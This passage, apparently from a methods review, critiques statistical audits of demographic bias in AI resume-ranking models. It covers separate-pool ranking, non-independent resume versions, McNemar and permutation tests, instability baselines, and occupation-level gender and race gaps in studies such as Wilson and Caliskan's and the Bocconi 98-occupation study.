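| Designers | 87 | 696 | 8 | 56 | 360 v 336 | 0.93 |
| Miscellaneous managers | 112 | 896 | 11 | 16 | 456 v 440 | 0.96 |
| Accountants and auditors | 133 | 1,064 | 13 | 24 | 544 v 520 | 0.96 |

This imaginary model has the same preference in every occupation, but its impact ratio is 1.00 for teachers and 0.83 for human resources workers. The difference comes entirely from the number of resumes, but a reader could easily mistake it for occupational bias.

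The table also shows that a small bias can produce a significant result. If the evaluator combines the job descriptions for each occupation, eight of the nine splits pass the usual threshold for significance. The weakest result, for chief executives, has a chi-square value of 5.4. A preference too small to move anyone above a different candidate could therefore give White names a significant lead in 89% of tests, close to the published 85.1%.

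In the real audit, versions of different resumes must have overlapped near the cutoff. When Wilson and Caliskan compared White men's names with Black men's, each teacher's resume had 40 versions and the 80 places again matched two whole resumes, so the split would have been exactly even without overlap. Instead, all three models selected the White men's names significantly more often. It is not clear from the published results how much the versions overlapped, and the amount could differ between occupations.

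When the pool contains all 80 versions of each resume, each applicant competes with 79 copies of themselves, which doesn't happen in real hiring. An evaluator can avoid this by giving each base resume one name at random, ranking the resumes, and repeating the process thousands of times with new random names. Each ranking then has one entry per applicant, and over many repetitions every resume competes under every name. With embeddings, the repetitions take almost no extra computation, because a version's score doesn't depend on the other resumes in the pool and the evaluator has already calculated all the scores.

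### The ManpowerGroup audit

The ManpowerGroup audit in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) is an example of separate ranking. The audit was meant to be cheap enough to repeat every time a company retrains its matching model. The paper illustrates the method by ranking all 100 base candidates for each of five jobs.

A language model first wrote base resumes without names or other signs of identity, including some that deliberately didn't match the job. It then rewrote each resume in nine versions that kept the qualifications the same but signalled combinations of gender, North African origin, age, distance from work, languages and disability. Although the paper describes changing one characteristic at a time, all nine versions change at least two. For example, V06 describes an older woman with a disability, so even a clear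 result for V06 would not show which of the three characteristics was responsible.

The pool includes candidates who don't match the job so that the evaluator can check whether a change of identity gets any of them onto the shortlist. If a system raises the score of everyone in a favoured group, an audit that includes only qualified people would miss the bias, because they would all stay on the shortlist.

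Another language model rewrote each resume as structured English text with fields for role, skills, speciality, expertise, education and domains. An embedding model trained on job data then compared this text with the job to rank the candidates. None of the fields is an obvious place for a name, age or home address, so much of the demographic signal may have disappeared before the embedding model received the text.

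Yashwant and colleagues calculated nine metrics for the baseline and each of the nine versions, using a shortlist of 10 for the first five metrics below and 15 for the other four. Each result counted as "pass", "investigate" or "fail".

| Metric | What it measures | Needed to pass | Range for the nine versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score delta | Average change in similarity score | At most 0.02 either way | 0.0013 to 0.0074 |
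| Rank change | Mean absolute rank change, divided by 10 | At most 0.50 | 0.430 to 0.533 |
| Flip rate | Share of all candidates who enter or leave the top 10 | At most 5% | 1.6% to 3.2% |
| Retention | Share of the baseline top 10 who stay | At least 0.80 | 0.84 to 0.92 |
| Impact ratio | Retention divided by the baseline's retention | At least 0.80 | 0.84 to 0.92 |
| Recall | Share of matching candidates in the top 15 | At least 0.80 | 0.82 to 0.88 |
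| NDCG | How high the matching candidates rank | At least 0.80 | 0.780 to 0.844 |
| Equal opportunity | Gap from baseline in the share of matching candidates selected | At most 0.10 | 0 to 0.04 |
| Equalized odds | The larger of that gap and the same gap for non-matching candidates | At most 0.10 | 0 to 0.04 |

Of the 90 results, 86 passed, four needed investigation and none failed. One of the four was for V06, which narrowly exceeded the limit for rank change, with an average move of 5.33 places. The other three were for NDCG. One of those was for the baseline, and it can't be evidence of bias because the baseline had no other version to be compared with. The paper describes these results as a worked example from a single run, not as a verdict on any system in use. The labels for which candidates matched the job followed a pattern fixed in advance, and no recruiter checked them.

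Several of the nine metrics repeat the same information. The flip rate follows from retention, because another candidate replaces each one who leaves a top ten. If retention is 0.84, eight of the 50 people on the five shortlists leave and eight others replace them, which is 16 changes among 500 rankings, or a flip rate of 3.2%. The impact ratio here equals retention, because the baseline keeps 100% of its own shortlist. The usual impact ratio compares selection rates, and in separate ranking it is always 1 because every version selects ten of 100 candidates, or 10%. The equal opportunity gap is the difference between a version's recall and the baseline's.

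### What separate ranking hides

The bigger problem is the pool. To see why, split the effect of an identity signal on candidate i's score into two parts:

new score = old score + c + eᵢ

Here c is the change shared by all candidates for the job, and eᵢ is the change specific to candidate i. In separate ranking, everyone in the pool has the same c, so it cancels out of every comparison and only the eᵢ can change anyone's rank. A model that subtracts 0.015 from the score of every candidate with a group B name therefore gets the same rank change, flip rate, retention and other rank-based metrics as a model with no bias.

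Ranking each group separately also defeats the purpose of including unqualified candidates. If a system raises everyone in a favoured group by the same amount, c, the order within that group doesn't change, so no unqualified candidate reaches the shortlist. In a mixed pool, some unqualified candidates from the favoured group might overtake qualified candidates from other groups. Comparing occupations doesn't help either, because c cancels out within each job even if it is positive for engineering jobs and negative for human resources jobs.

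Yashwant and colleagues ranked each version separately so that changes in rank would not depend on comparing scores across versions. But when people from different groups apply for the same job, those comparisons decide who gets an interview.

The score delta shows a shared change, since the average of c + eᵢ stays close to c when the individual effects cancel out. However, a uniform drop of 0.015 passes the limit of 0.02, and the paper's relaxed limit for executives is 0.04. In the example with five resumes, the same drop gave group B one interview for every three that went to group A. No fixed limit on the score delta can be right for every pool, because the effect of a drop on selection depends on how closely the pool's scores cluster.

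In the audit, every version scored slightly higher on average than the baseline, but only V06's increase was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The ranks were much less stable than these averages suggest. Candidates in every version moved more than four places on average, even in V09, where the average score changed by just 0.0013. Individual scores must have risen and fallen by larger amounts that mostly cancelled out. Separate ranking is good at detecting this kind of reshuffling, and an evaluator who has the scores can also detect the shared change by ranking all the versions again in a mixed pool.

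## Telling demographic bias from chance and instability

One demographic group may appear near the top of a ranking more often than another because of bias, chance, or instability, meaning that the model's rankings shift whenever anything on a resume changes. Significance tests estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large, provided that the evaluator counts the evidence correctly. To measure instability, the evaluator has to change something unrelated to race or gender and see how far the ranking moves.

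### The same gap with more selections

Suppose 92 of the 160 versions selected for a job have White names and 68 have Black names. Chance would give about 80 of each, so the chi-square statistic is 12²/80 + 12²/80 = 3.6, just short of the 3.84 needed for significance. If ten jobs each produce this split, the combined totals are 920 and 680, and the statistic is 120²/800 + 120²/800 = 36. White names have 57.5% of the places in both cases, but the statistic grows in proportion to the number of selections, so almost any gap will be significant in a large enough audit.

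With few selections, only a large gap is significant. Wilson and colleagues give 30 to 20 as the smallest significant split of 50 places, and they use the matching ratio of 0.666 as an alternative to the four-fifths rule. But the chi-square statistic for a 30 to 20 split is 5²/25 + 5²/25 = 2, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The smallest significant split is 32 to 18, a ratio of 0.56. The 20.72% of GritLM's rankings that fell below 0.666 therefore probably include some without a significant gap.

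The meaning of the 85.1% figure depends on whether each test covered a single job or pooled all the jobs in an occupation, which Wilson and Caliskan don't specify. For a significant lead, White names would need 58% of the 160 selections for one teaching job, but only 51% of the 8,320 selections for all teaching jobs.

The evidence on this point is mixed. The 2024 paper says that every test had at least 160 resumes, the number for one teaching job. Wilson and colleagues later described the results as averages over the rankings for individual jobs. But every job in an occupation has the same number of places, so the average split equals the pooled split, and their description doesn't settle the question.

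The results suggest that the tests pooled jobs. In the comparison of White men's and Black men's names, each teaching job had 80 places, and a split would have to be at least 49 to 31, a ratio of 0.63, to be significant in a test of that size. GritLM's average ratio for these groups was 0.763 in the top 50, yet it significantly preferred White men's names in all nine occupations. If the tests did pool jobs, many of the significant preferences could be small. The code is public, so anyone who wants to rely on the 85.1% figure can check whether they did.

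Pooling results across jobs can also hide a gap. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4 million real applications to 156 employers, all assessed by one vendor's algorithms. Earlier research that pooled a vendor's data had found little adverse impact, the legal term for a selection rate well below that of the most successful group. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found that 25.87% of Black applicants' applications went to positions with adverse impact against them. Evaluators should therefore publish results for each job as well as the pooled result.

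### Versions of a resume are not independent

A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if chance alone produced it. The chi-square test calculates this probability as if each selected version were independent of the others. But 80 versions of one resume differ only in the name, so their scores rise and fall together.

*Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026) describes a similar mistake in its own audit of six embedding models. The audit used 99,000 biographies from 28 professions and measured how similar men's and women's biographies were within each profession. An early version of the test used every possible pairing of a man's and a woman's biography, up to 290 million for a single profession. The p-value was practically zero for a difference of only 0.0046 between average similarities. Because each biography appeared in thousands of pairs,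 the pairs provided far less independent evidence than their number suggested.

Yadav then gave each model one score per profession and compared models across the 28 professions. One fine-tuned model no longer differed significantly from its base model (p = 0.218). Two others, which had learned to imitate a teacher model, scored lower than the base model in all 28 professions, giving the smallest p-value the test allows (2/2²⁸, or about 7 × 10⁻⁹). But this difference changed, and sometimes reversed, when Yadav recentred the embeddings. Even when a valid test rules out chance, a difference may still depend on how the evaluator measures similarity.

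In a ranking audit, dependence can make p-values too large or too small. Within one job's ranking, the model often selects every version of the best resumes, with equal numbers from each group. The split between groups therefore varies less than 160 coin tosses would, and the test finds too few significant gaps. Across jobs, the same resumes and names are reused. If a model gives unusually high scores to resumes headed "May Williams", it will probably do so for most of the 52 teaching jobs. A pooled test treats each of those jobs as independent evidence, which makes the p-value much too small.

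### Tests that fit the design

When each resume has one version per group, McNemar's test is a simple remedy. It ignores pairs in which both versions succeed or both fail, and compares the remaining pairs:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of pairs in which only the first version succeeds, and c is the number in which only the second does. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the man in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827. The statistic is 923²/2,577 = 331, far above 3.84. The gap is still small, at 1.92 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.71 to 2.13. (A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies, if its assumptions hold.)

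McNemar's test accounts for the link between two versions of one resume, but not for names or resumes that recur in many pairs. To account for this recurrence, the evaluator can resample whole resumes. With 20 teachers' resumes, the evaluator draws 20 at random, allowing repeats, then ranks all versions of the drawn resumes and recalculates the gap. After a few thousand such draws, the middle 95% of the gaps forms an interval. Any given resume will be missing from about 36% of the new pools, since (19/20)²⁰ ≈ 0.36. To check whether White names lead only because of one resume near the cutoff, the evaluator can look at the pools without it.

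The evaluator can resample jobs in the same way, keeping all the results for each job together. Wilson and colleagues resampled GritLM's results and got an interval of 54.11% to 56.70% for the share of rankings below the four-fifths threshold. That interval is as narrow as one would expect from about 5,700 independent rankings, but there were only 571 job descriptions, each used with ten differently worded instructions. The resampling probably treated each job as ten separate jobs. If the ten rankings for a job were nearly identical, the correct interval would be about 51% to 60%, and the interval for the average impact ratio would widen from 0.759–0.768 to roughly 0.749–0.777.

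To test whether the result depends on a few odd names, the evaluator can run a permutation test, which compares the gap between the racial groups with the gaps between arbitrary groups of the same names. Each shuffle randomly splits the 80 names into two groups of 40, with equal numbers of men's and women's names in each, and the evaluator recalculates the gap. If 400 of 5,000 shuffles produce a gap at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.08. With embeddings, the evaluator can reuse the existing scores for every shuffle.

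Running more tests makes a false alarm more likely. At the usual threshold, one test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but 27 independent tests have a 75% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95²⁷ = 0.75). *JobFair* (2024), a framework for measuring gender bias in language models, reports that seven of ten models had a significant bias against men in at least one industry. Such a result becomes more likely by chance as the number of industries grows, unless the researchers correct for the number of tests.

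The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 27 tests, each p-value must be below 0.05/27 = 0.0019, which raises the required chi-square value from 3.84 to about 9.7. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/27, the next with 0.05 × 2/27, and so on, and counts as significant every result up to the last one that passes. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5%.

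Chance alone would produce only one or two significant results in 27 tests, so it can't explain 23. But neither correction helps if all 27 tests use the same unrepresentative names, because every test then has the same error.

An evaluator should also report the size of each gap with an uncertainty interval. When a test finds no significant gap, a wide interval shows that it may have had too little data to detect one. Yadav warns against mistaking such a result for a lack of bias. In the hiring studies that Wilson and colleagues reviewed, 21 of 28 sets of results had no measure of uncertainty.

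An interval must still be compared with the right benchmark. For GritLM's average ratio of 0.763, that benchmark is about 0.81, the average that awarding 50 places by fair coin flips would produce, rather than 1.

### Small score gaps and large selection gaps

An appendix to the Wilson and Caliskan paper compares the groups' average similarity scores. Significant differences are much rarer there than in the selection tests:

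| Comparison | Occupations with a significant difference in average score | Selection tests with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| White v Black | 4 of 9 | 93.7% |
| Male v female | 2 of 9 | 17 of 27 |
| White male v White female | 1 of 9 | 12 of 27 |
| White female v Black female | 6 of 9 | 20 of 27 |
| Black female v Black male | 6 of 9 | 22 of 27 |
| White male v Black male | 4 of 9 | 27 of 27 |

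White men's names had a significantly higher average score than Black men's in only four of the nine occupations, but all three models selected White men's names significantly more often in all nine.

A cutoff can produce this pattern from a tiny preference. In the imaginary audit described earlier, even the smallest preference for White names split the 176 places for a human resources job 96 to 80. The same split over 27 jobs totals 2,592 to 2,160, which gives a chi-square value of 39.

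Now suppose that a White name adds just 0.0001 to the score, that the standard deviation of the scores is 0.03, and that the evaluator runs an ordinary unpaired test on the averages. With 22 resumes, 40 versions per group and 27 jobs, each group has 22 × 40 × 27 = 23,760 scores, so the test statistic is

0.0001 / (0.03 × √(2/23,760)) = 0.36

The test statistic would need to be about 1.96 to be significant. Differences between resumes obscure the effect of the names, but a paired test would remove those differences by comparing each resume with itself under different names. Names may also matter more for the best-matching resumes, which an evaluator could check by plotting the score gap against rank.

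### A reversed gender result

No significance test would catch swapped group labels, because the statistic is the same whichever group is ahead. According to the recruiting company Pin (2026), Wilson and Caliskan issued a correction in August 2026 after finding that a coding error had reversed every result that compared men with women without separating them by race. In the corrected results, the models preferred female names in 51.9% of tests and male names in 11.1%. Pin adds that the error did not affect the results for race or for combinations of race and gender, and that a team at Salzburg University replicated those results.

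The correction resolves the puzzle in the original results, where male names won more tests overall although female names won more within each race. The appendix had the same contradiction. On average, for miscellaneous managers, men scored higher than women overall, but White women scored higher than White men and Black women scored higher than Black men. With equal numbers of names in each group, that is impossible for any single model.

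The exceptions also reverse. GritLM's apparent preference for female names among engineers, sales workers and marketing managers becomes a preference for male names, and the extra significant results in the test with only a name and job title now favour male names.

An evaluator can check for this error by adding a known bias to the scores. Adding 0.05 to the score of every candidate with a woman's name should make the analysis show a strong preference for women. If it shows a preference for men, the labels are reversed.

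### Rankings that change with the spacing

Seshadri and colleagues provide the best evidence on instability. They used synthetic resumes, which Cohere's Command-R model wrote for 22 professions, and Kaggle resumes from 24 fields. They chose 11 professions from the first set and 11 fields from the second, and found seven LinkedIn job advertisements for each, 154 in all. They took names from North Carolina voter records. The results below use the synthetic resumes unless stated otherwise.

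The split was significantly uneven for 3.66% of individual advertisements, less than the about 5% expected by chance. These tests therefore provide no evidence of bias on average, though they may be too conservative for a single job. When advertisements were pooled by occupation, 30.68% of tests were significant, which corresponds to 27 of 88 (11 occupations, four models and two cutoffs). With four groups, the chi-square value must exceed 7.81 to be significant. If one advertisement has a value of 1.2, pooling seven with the same imbalance gives 8.4, so the pooled test can be significant even if no single advertisement comes close.

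After their names were changed to signal another race or gender, an average of 45.75% of the top five resumes dropped out of the top five. Even with a shortlist of 100, every model excluded more than 12%. OpenAI's two models had the highest exclusion and Cohere's had the lowest, although a Cohere model had written the resumes. Averaged over the three shortlist sizes, exclusion was 31.78% for gender changes and 31.66% for race changes. It was lower with the Kaggle resumes, about 25% for both, probably because the synthetic resumes were more alike.

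Seshadri and colleagues then made placebo changes, which should not affect a candidate's chances. They replaced names with others from the same group, matched on how often they appear in a large text collection. These replacements excluded candidates about as often as names that signalled another race or gender. They also replaced ten characters with ones from neighbouring keys to imitate typing errors, and replaced line breaks with spaces. The spacing change alone removed 72.76% of the resumes in Mistral's top five. Averaged over all models and shortlist sizes, it excluded 27.98% of the synthetic resumes and 15.35% of the Kaggle resumes, somewhat less than changing names did.

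Exclusion is high partly because the researchers measure it only for resumes that reached the top five. A resume near the cutoff may have made it because its name happened to raise its score a little. A randomly chosen replacement name will usually help less, so the resume tends to drop in rank even if the model has no preference between groups.

### When instability explains a gap

Seshadri and colleagues infer that unfair results may stem partly from general instability. Their placebo tests support this and mean that an exclusion rate of 46% is not in itself evidence of racial or gender bias. But similar exclusion rates within and between groups don't rule out bias.

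Suppose changing the name on a resume moves its score up or down at random, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.010, and the resume starts 0.010 above the cutoff. Replacing the name with another from the same group then excludes the resume 15.9% of the time. Now suppose Black names also lower every score by 0.002. Changing a White name to a Black one excludes the resume 21.2% of the time, and changing a Black name to a White one excludes it 11.5% of the time. The average of the two directions is 16.3%, almost the same as the rate for swaps within a group, so an evaluator who compared only the averages would miss the bias.

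With Mistral's model, changing men's names to women's excluded 63.28% of the top five resumes, while changing women's names to men's excluded only 27.93%. Random instability should affect both directions about equally, so a gap of 35 points is strong evidence that the model favoured the men's names in this test. This is consistent with White men being the largest group in most of that model's shortlists. With the other three models, changing women's names to men's excluded more resumes than the reverse, as did changing White names to Black names.

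The direction of the change in race also mattered when the researchers added awards, volunteering and clubs that matched the name. Compared with changing the name alone, these additions raised exclusion by 16.41 points for changes from White to Black and by 2.90 points for changes from Black to White. Instability alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference, but some of it could reflect how relevant or impressive the additions were, since Command-R wrote them separately for each group.

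Even a gap that always favors the same group may come from instability if the audit uses few names. In the example above, suppose each name has the same effect on every resume and Black names carry no general penalty. The average effects of two randomly chosen sets of 20 names would still typically differ by about 0.0022, slightly more than the penalty of 0.002. Adding resumes or jobs would not shrink this difference, because it would recur for every one of them. Using 100 names per group would typically reduce it to about 0.001. A gap is more convincing as evidence of bias if it keeps its direction with new sets of names, and Wilson and Caliskan's racial result did not keep its direction when they changed the White names.

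An applicant who loses an interview because of a line break is no better off than one who loses it because of demographic bias. A line break has nothing to do with the job, and a ranking this unstable is a poor basis for choosing anyone. Instability can also disadvantage a group. If scores vary more for one group's names than for another's, the groups will have different shares of the top places even when their average scores are equal. Employers can reduce some of this instability by converting every resume to the same format before scoring it.

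### Subtracting the within-group baseline

To separate a preference from instability, an evaluator can measure both on the same resumes. Suppose an audit covers 200 jobs and starts with the top five resumes for each, all with White names. The evaluator replaces each name with another White name, records whether the resume stays in the top five, then restores it and repeats the test with a Black name. The competitors stay unchanged. The evaluator then does the same with a pool of Black names. These are invented results:

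| Name change | Excluded, out of 1,000 | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| White to White | 400 | 40% |
| White to Black | 480 | 48% |
| Black to Black | 410 | 41% |
| Black to White | 340 | 34% |

On average, changes between groups exclude 41% and changes within groups exclude 40.5%, so race appears to make almost no difference. Subtracting the baseline separately for each direction gives a different answer:

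White to Black: 48% − 40% = +8 points

Black to White: 34% − 41% = −7 points

Resumes with White names lose their places more often when the name is changed to a Black name than when it is changed to another White name. Resumes with Black names lose their places less often when the name is changed to a White name than when it is changed to another Black name. Most of the exclusion comes from instability, but the model also favors White names.

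The evaluator can check the 8-point difference with McNemar's test, because each resume received both a Black and a White replacement name. Suppose 310 resumes dropped out with both names, 170 only with the Black name and 90 only with the White name. The statistic is (170 − 90)²/260 = 24.6, which is significant. Five resumes from the same job are not independent, so the evaluator should resample the 200 jobs to compute the interval around the difference.

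The baseline is fair only if names swapped within a group differ as much as names swapped between groups. Seshadri and colleagues' list of White women's names includes Kaitlin, Kaitlyn and Katelyn, and swapping one of these for another may barely change the embedding. That would make the baseline too low and exaggerate the bias. The evaluator should match within-group and between-group replacements on frequency, length and similarity of spelling to the original name, and try several replacements for each resume.

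If both differences are close to zero and their intervals are narrow, the audit has found little beyond instability. If both are clearly positive, changing the group changes the ranking more than changing the name alone, but neither group has a consistent advantage. That can happen when a model ranks one group higher for some jobs and the other group higher for the rest.

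## Separating occupational bias from a general preference

Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. An evaluator looking for occupational bias therefore has to measure the gap in each occupation and compare it with something that varies between occupations, usually the group's share of the occupation's workforce.

### Splitting the gap into three parts

The gap in any one occupation can be written as

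gap = average gap + slope × (share − average share) + remainder

Here the gap is women's selection rate minus men's, in percentage points, and the share is the percentage of workers in that occupation who are women. The average gap measures the general preference. The slope is how many points the gap changes for each one-point increase in the share. The remainder is the part of the gap that the straight line doesn't predict. Subtracting the average share makes the first term the average gap, rather than the predicted gap in an occupation with no women, and doesn't change the slope.

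Suppose an evaluator tests three imaginary models on three occupations:

| Model | Gap at 20% women | Gap at 50% women | Gap at 80% women | Average gap | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| B | −6 | 0 | +6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C | −10 | −4 | +2 | −4 | 0.2 |

For model B, the slope is (6 − (−6)) / (80 − 20) = 0.2. Model A has only a general preference for men, model B has only occupational bias, and model C has both.

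An evaluator who reported only averages would find no bias in model B, although it puts women 6 points behind in one occupation and men 6 points behind in another. They would also find no difference between A and C. Model C's average depends heavily on the choice of jobs. Its line crosses zero at occupations that are 70% women, so an audit that covered mainly nursing and childcare could conclude that C favours women.

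Counting how many occupations favour each group has a different weakness, because the count doesn't reflect the size of the gaps. Suppose a fourth model has gaps of −10, −7 and −4. Men are ahead in every occupation, as with model A, so the count is three out of three for both models, even though the fourth model's largest gap is two and a half times its smallest.

A bias can also depend on the occupation without following the workforce. Gaps of +3, −6 and +3 average zero and have zero slope, so the whole bias is in the remainder. Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) found a milder case when they switched the gender on more than 14,000 synthetic Mexican resumes in six occupations. The gap for truck drivers went in the opposite direction from the gaps for nurses and primary teachers, as workforce shares would predict. But women also had the advantage for chief financial officer, a job that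 men usually hold.

Models can develop such a pattern even with no workforce to copy. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago had language models play a hiring game. The candidates came from four invented ethnic groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, and all were equally likely to succeed in any job. After each hire, the player learned whether it had worked out. People who played the game tended not to hire another Tufa as a doctor once one had failed, and the models were more prone to such biases than people were. Invented groups have no workforce statistics, so only the remainder could capture a bias like this.

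### The argument for a general preference

Wilson and Caliskan attribute the gaps in their 2024 audit to "default model preferences rather than occupational patterns learned during training". Their evidence is the few tests that went against the overall result. The models favored Black names only for miscellaneous managers and secondary school teachers, occupations in which 9.2% and 6.1% of US workers are Black. If the models' preferences matched workforce demographics, one would expect the exceptions among human resources workers, 14.7% of whom are Black. In the original gender results, the models favored female names for engineers, miscellaneous sales workers, and marketing and sales managers, and none of these occupations has the largest share of women either.

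They also suggest a mechanism. White people and men are the default in all kinds of text, so a model may learn that default so thoroughly that it obscures the model's weaker associations with particular occupations.

This is plausible, but the test behind it is weak. Wilson and Caliskan refer to a "lack of correlation" between workforce statistics and the models' preferences without reporting a correlation coefficient, which would run from −1 through 0 (no linear relationship) to 1. With so few occupations, a coefficient would have to be large to be distinguishable from chance. The threshold for n occupations is

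r = t / √(t² + n − 2)

where t is the critical value of the t-distribution, 2.365 for nine occupations. That gives 2.365 / √(5.59 + 7) = 0.67. If the true correlation were 0.5, which would be a substantial occupational pattern, an audit of nine occupations would miss it about three times in four. With 98 occupations, the threshold falls to 0.20.

The nine occupations also cover a narrow range. Black workers' shares run only from 5.0% to 14.7%, while women's run from 15.4% to 76.5%. This matters because the standard error of the slope is

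standard error = σ / √Σ(share − average share)²

where σ is the typical size of the remainder. The sum is about 102 for Black workers' shares and 2,529 for women's. With the same σ, the slope for race is therefore about five times as uncertain as the slope for gender. All nine occupations are managerial, professional or sales jobs. The audit has no builders, drivers, cleaners, nurses or childcare workers, so it leaves out much of the work in which one would expect the strongest stereotypes.

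Another problem is that the argument uses only the exceptions. If White names are favored in about 23 of 27 tests, nearly every occupation has the same result, leaving little variation for workforce shares to explain.

After the correction that Pin reported, GritLM prefers men among engineers, not women. Occupational bias would produce the same preference in such a male-dominated job, so the argument's best example on gender no longer supports it either.

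### What the appendix shows for each occupation

Wilson and Caliskan's appendix lists the occupations in which one group's names had significantly higher average similarity scores. The results vary most for resumes cut down to a name and a job title. The table shows those results beside the workforce shares. The gender column reverses the published direction, on the assumption that the correction also applies to these results.

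| Occupation | Women in workforce | Higher-scoring gender, corrected | Black workers in workforce | Higher-scoring race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human resources workers | 76.5% | Female | 14.7% | Black |
| Accountants and auditors | 57.0% | Female | 11.9% | Black |
| Secondary school teachers | 56.9% | Female | 6.1% | Black |
| Miscellaneous sales workers | 56.1% | Male | 12.0% | Black |
| Designers | 52.0% | Female | 6.6% | Depends on model |
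| Marketing and sales managers | 47.7% | Neither | 5.0% | Depends on model |
| Miscellaneous managers | 37.5% | Female | 9.2% | Depends on model |
| Chief executives | 30.6% | Male | 5.2% | White |
| Miscellaneous engineers | 15.4% | Depends on model | 5.9% | Depends on model |

The race results partly match the racial makeup of each occupation. Black names scored higher in the three occupations with the largest shares of Black workers, and White names consistently scored higher only for chief executives, the occupation with the second-smallest share. Teachers are the obvious exception to this pattern.

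In a rough calculation that scores a result favoring Black names as +1, a result favoring White names as −1, and a mixed result as 0, the correlation with the Black share of the workforce is 0.69, just above the threshold. A permutation test gives a p-value of 0.04, because 25 of the 630 ways to distribute four +1s, one −1 and four 0s among nine occupations produce a correlation at least this strong in either direction.

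Wilson and Caliskan did not make this calculation, and it is not enough to establish occupational bias. Nobody planned the test in advance, and the coding ignores the size of each difference. The pattern is also weaker elsewhere in the appendix. With full resumes, White names scored higher for chief executives, marketing and sales managers, and designers, while Black names scored higher for miscellaneous managers. The correlation there is 0.49. With the equally frequent names, Black names scored higher for engineers, miscellaneous managers and accountants, and the correlation drops to 0.10.

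Even a firm correlation would be hard to interpret. Across the nine occupations, the Black and female shares of the workforce correlate at 0.67. Chief executives are mostly White and male and very well paid, so a model that associated White names with high pay or seniority could produce much the same results.

The gender results are less consistent. As originally published, male names scored higher for human resources workers and female names for chief executives, the opposite of the workforce's gender makeup. The same coding gives a correlation of −0.41. Reversing the labels makes it +0.41, still well below 0.67. With full resumes, only accountants and miscellaneous managers had a significant gender difference, and the correlation is about zero.

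The comparison between Black women's and Black men's names doesn't depend on the correction, and the differences don't appear to follow the makeup of the workforce. Black women's names scored significantly higher in six occupations, including engineers but not human resources workers. The human resources result may mean little, because that occupation had only 22 resumes and 27 job descriptions, and a small sample makes any difference harder to detect.

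A pattern is probably easiest to see in the shortest texts, which contain no work history to outweigh an association between a name and a kind of work. Racial bias may vary by occupation in a way that full resumes mostly hide, but the published figures are too sparse to confirm this or rule it out.

### The Bocconi study of 98 occupations

*Automating inequality?*, published online in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 16 November 2026, is a much broader test of gender bias. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), researchers at Bocconi University in Milan randomly assigned the applicant's gender in the prompt and had six language models write 35,280 resumes for 98 occupations. That is 60 resumes for each combination of model and occupation. The paper then examines how models scored the resumes and what pay they recommended.

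Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, lists the models as OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.1, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2. These are generative rather than embedding models, so the study doesn't repeat the 2024 audit, but it covers the ends of the range that the audit left out.

In occupations where women make up less than 10% of workers, women's resumes scored about 2.7% lower than men's. Where women make up more than 80%, their resumes scored higher by about the same amount. The average gap across all occupations was close to zero. This is the pattern of model B. None of the nine occupations in the 2024 audit falls into either of these two ranges, where the pattern was clearest.

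Even a 2.7% gap in scores can affect who is selected. When the researchers simulated a first round of selection, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely to get through.

The pay recommendations look more like model C. When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, the models recommended 1.6% less for women on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations where the real pay gap is especially large, the difference reached about $186. The same models can therefore have almost no average gap on one measure and a clear gap on another.

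The gap in scores could have arisen because the models wrote weaker resumes for women or because they judged the same resume differently, and Antipov reports that both happened. Women's resumes more often emphasised friendliness and willingness to help colleagues. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a program could still identify the intended gender 81% of the time. The models also gave different scores to otherwise identical resumes when only the stated gender changed. This difference in scoring is the effect to compare with a name audit, which also keeps the rest of the resume the same.

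Giving the models detailed information about education and experience made the resumes less stereotyped, but the bias in scoring remained. Asking for gender neutrality had little effect. Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School notes in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that asking the models to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, and Antipov adds that this happened regardless of occupation. Such an instruction is the wrong fix for a bias like model B's, because it shifts the average gap between men's and women's scores rather than the slope of that gap across occupations.

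Carrasco Farré thinks earlier studies may have disagreed because opposite gaps cancelled out, and he recommends auditing each occupation separately. Cancellation can't be the whole explanation, because some studies found average gaps well away from zero. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) asked 22 models to choose between pairs of resumes for the same profession, one with a male and one with a female first name, then swapped the names. All of the models favoured the female names. In an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious resumes, described in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, leading models also favoured women overall and put Black men at a disadvantage. These average gaps could coexist with a slope, as in model C, but a slope alone wouldn't produce them unless the jobs were mostly ones that women already do.

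The Bocconi group's results seem to have changed over time. In a seminar abstract from December 2024, *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) reported that models discriminated against women, most strongly in male-dominated or highly unequal occupations. By the published version, the overall gap in scores had almost disappeared, but the difference between occupations remained. Newer models, a different set of occupations or a different analysis could have contributed to the change.

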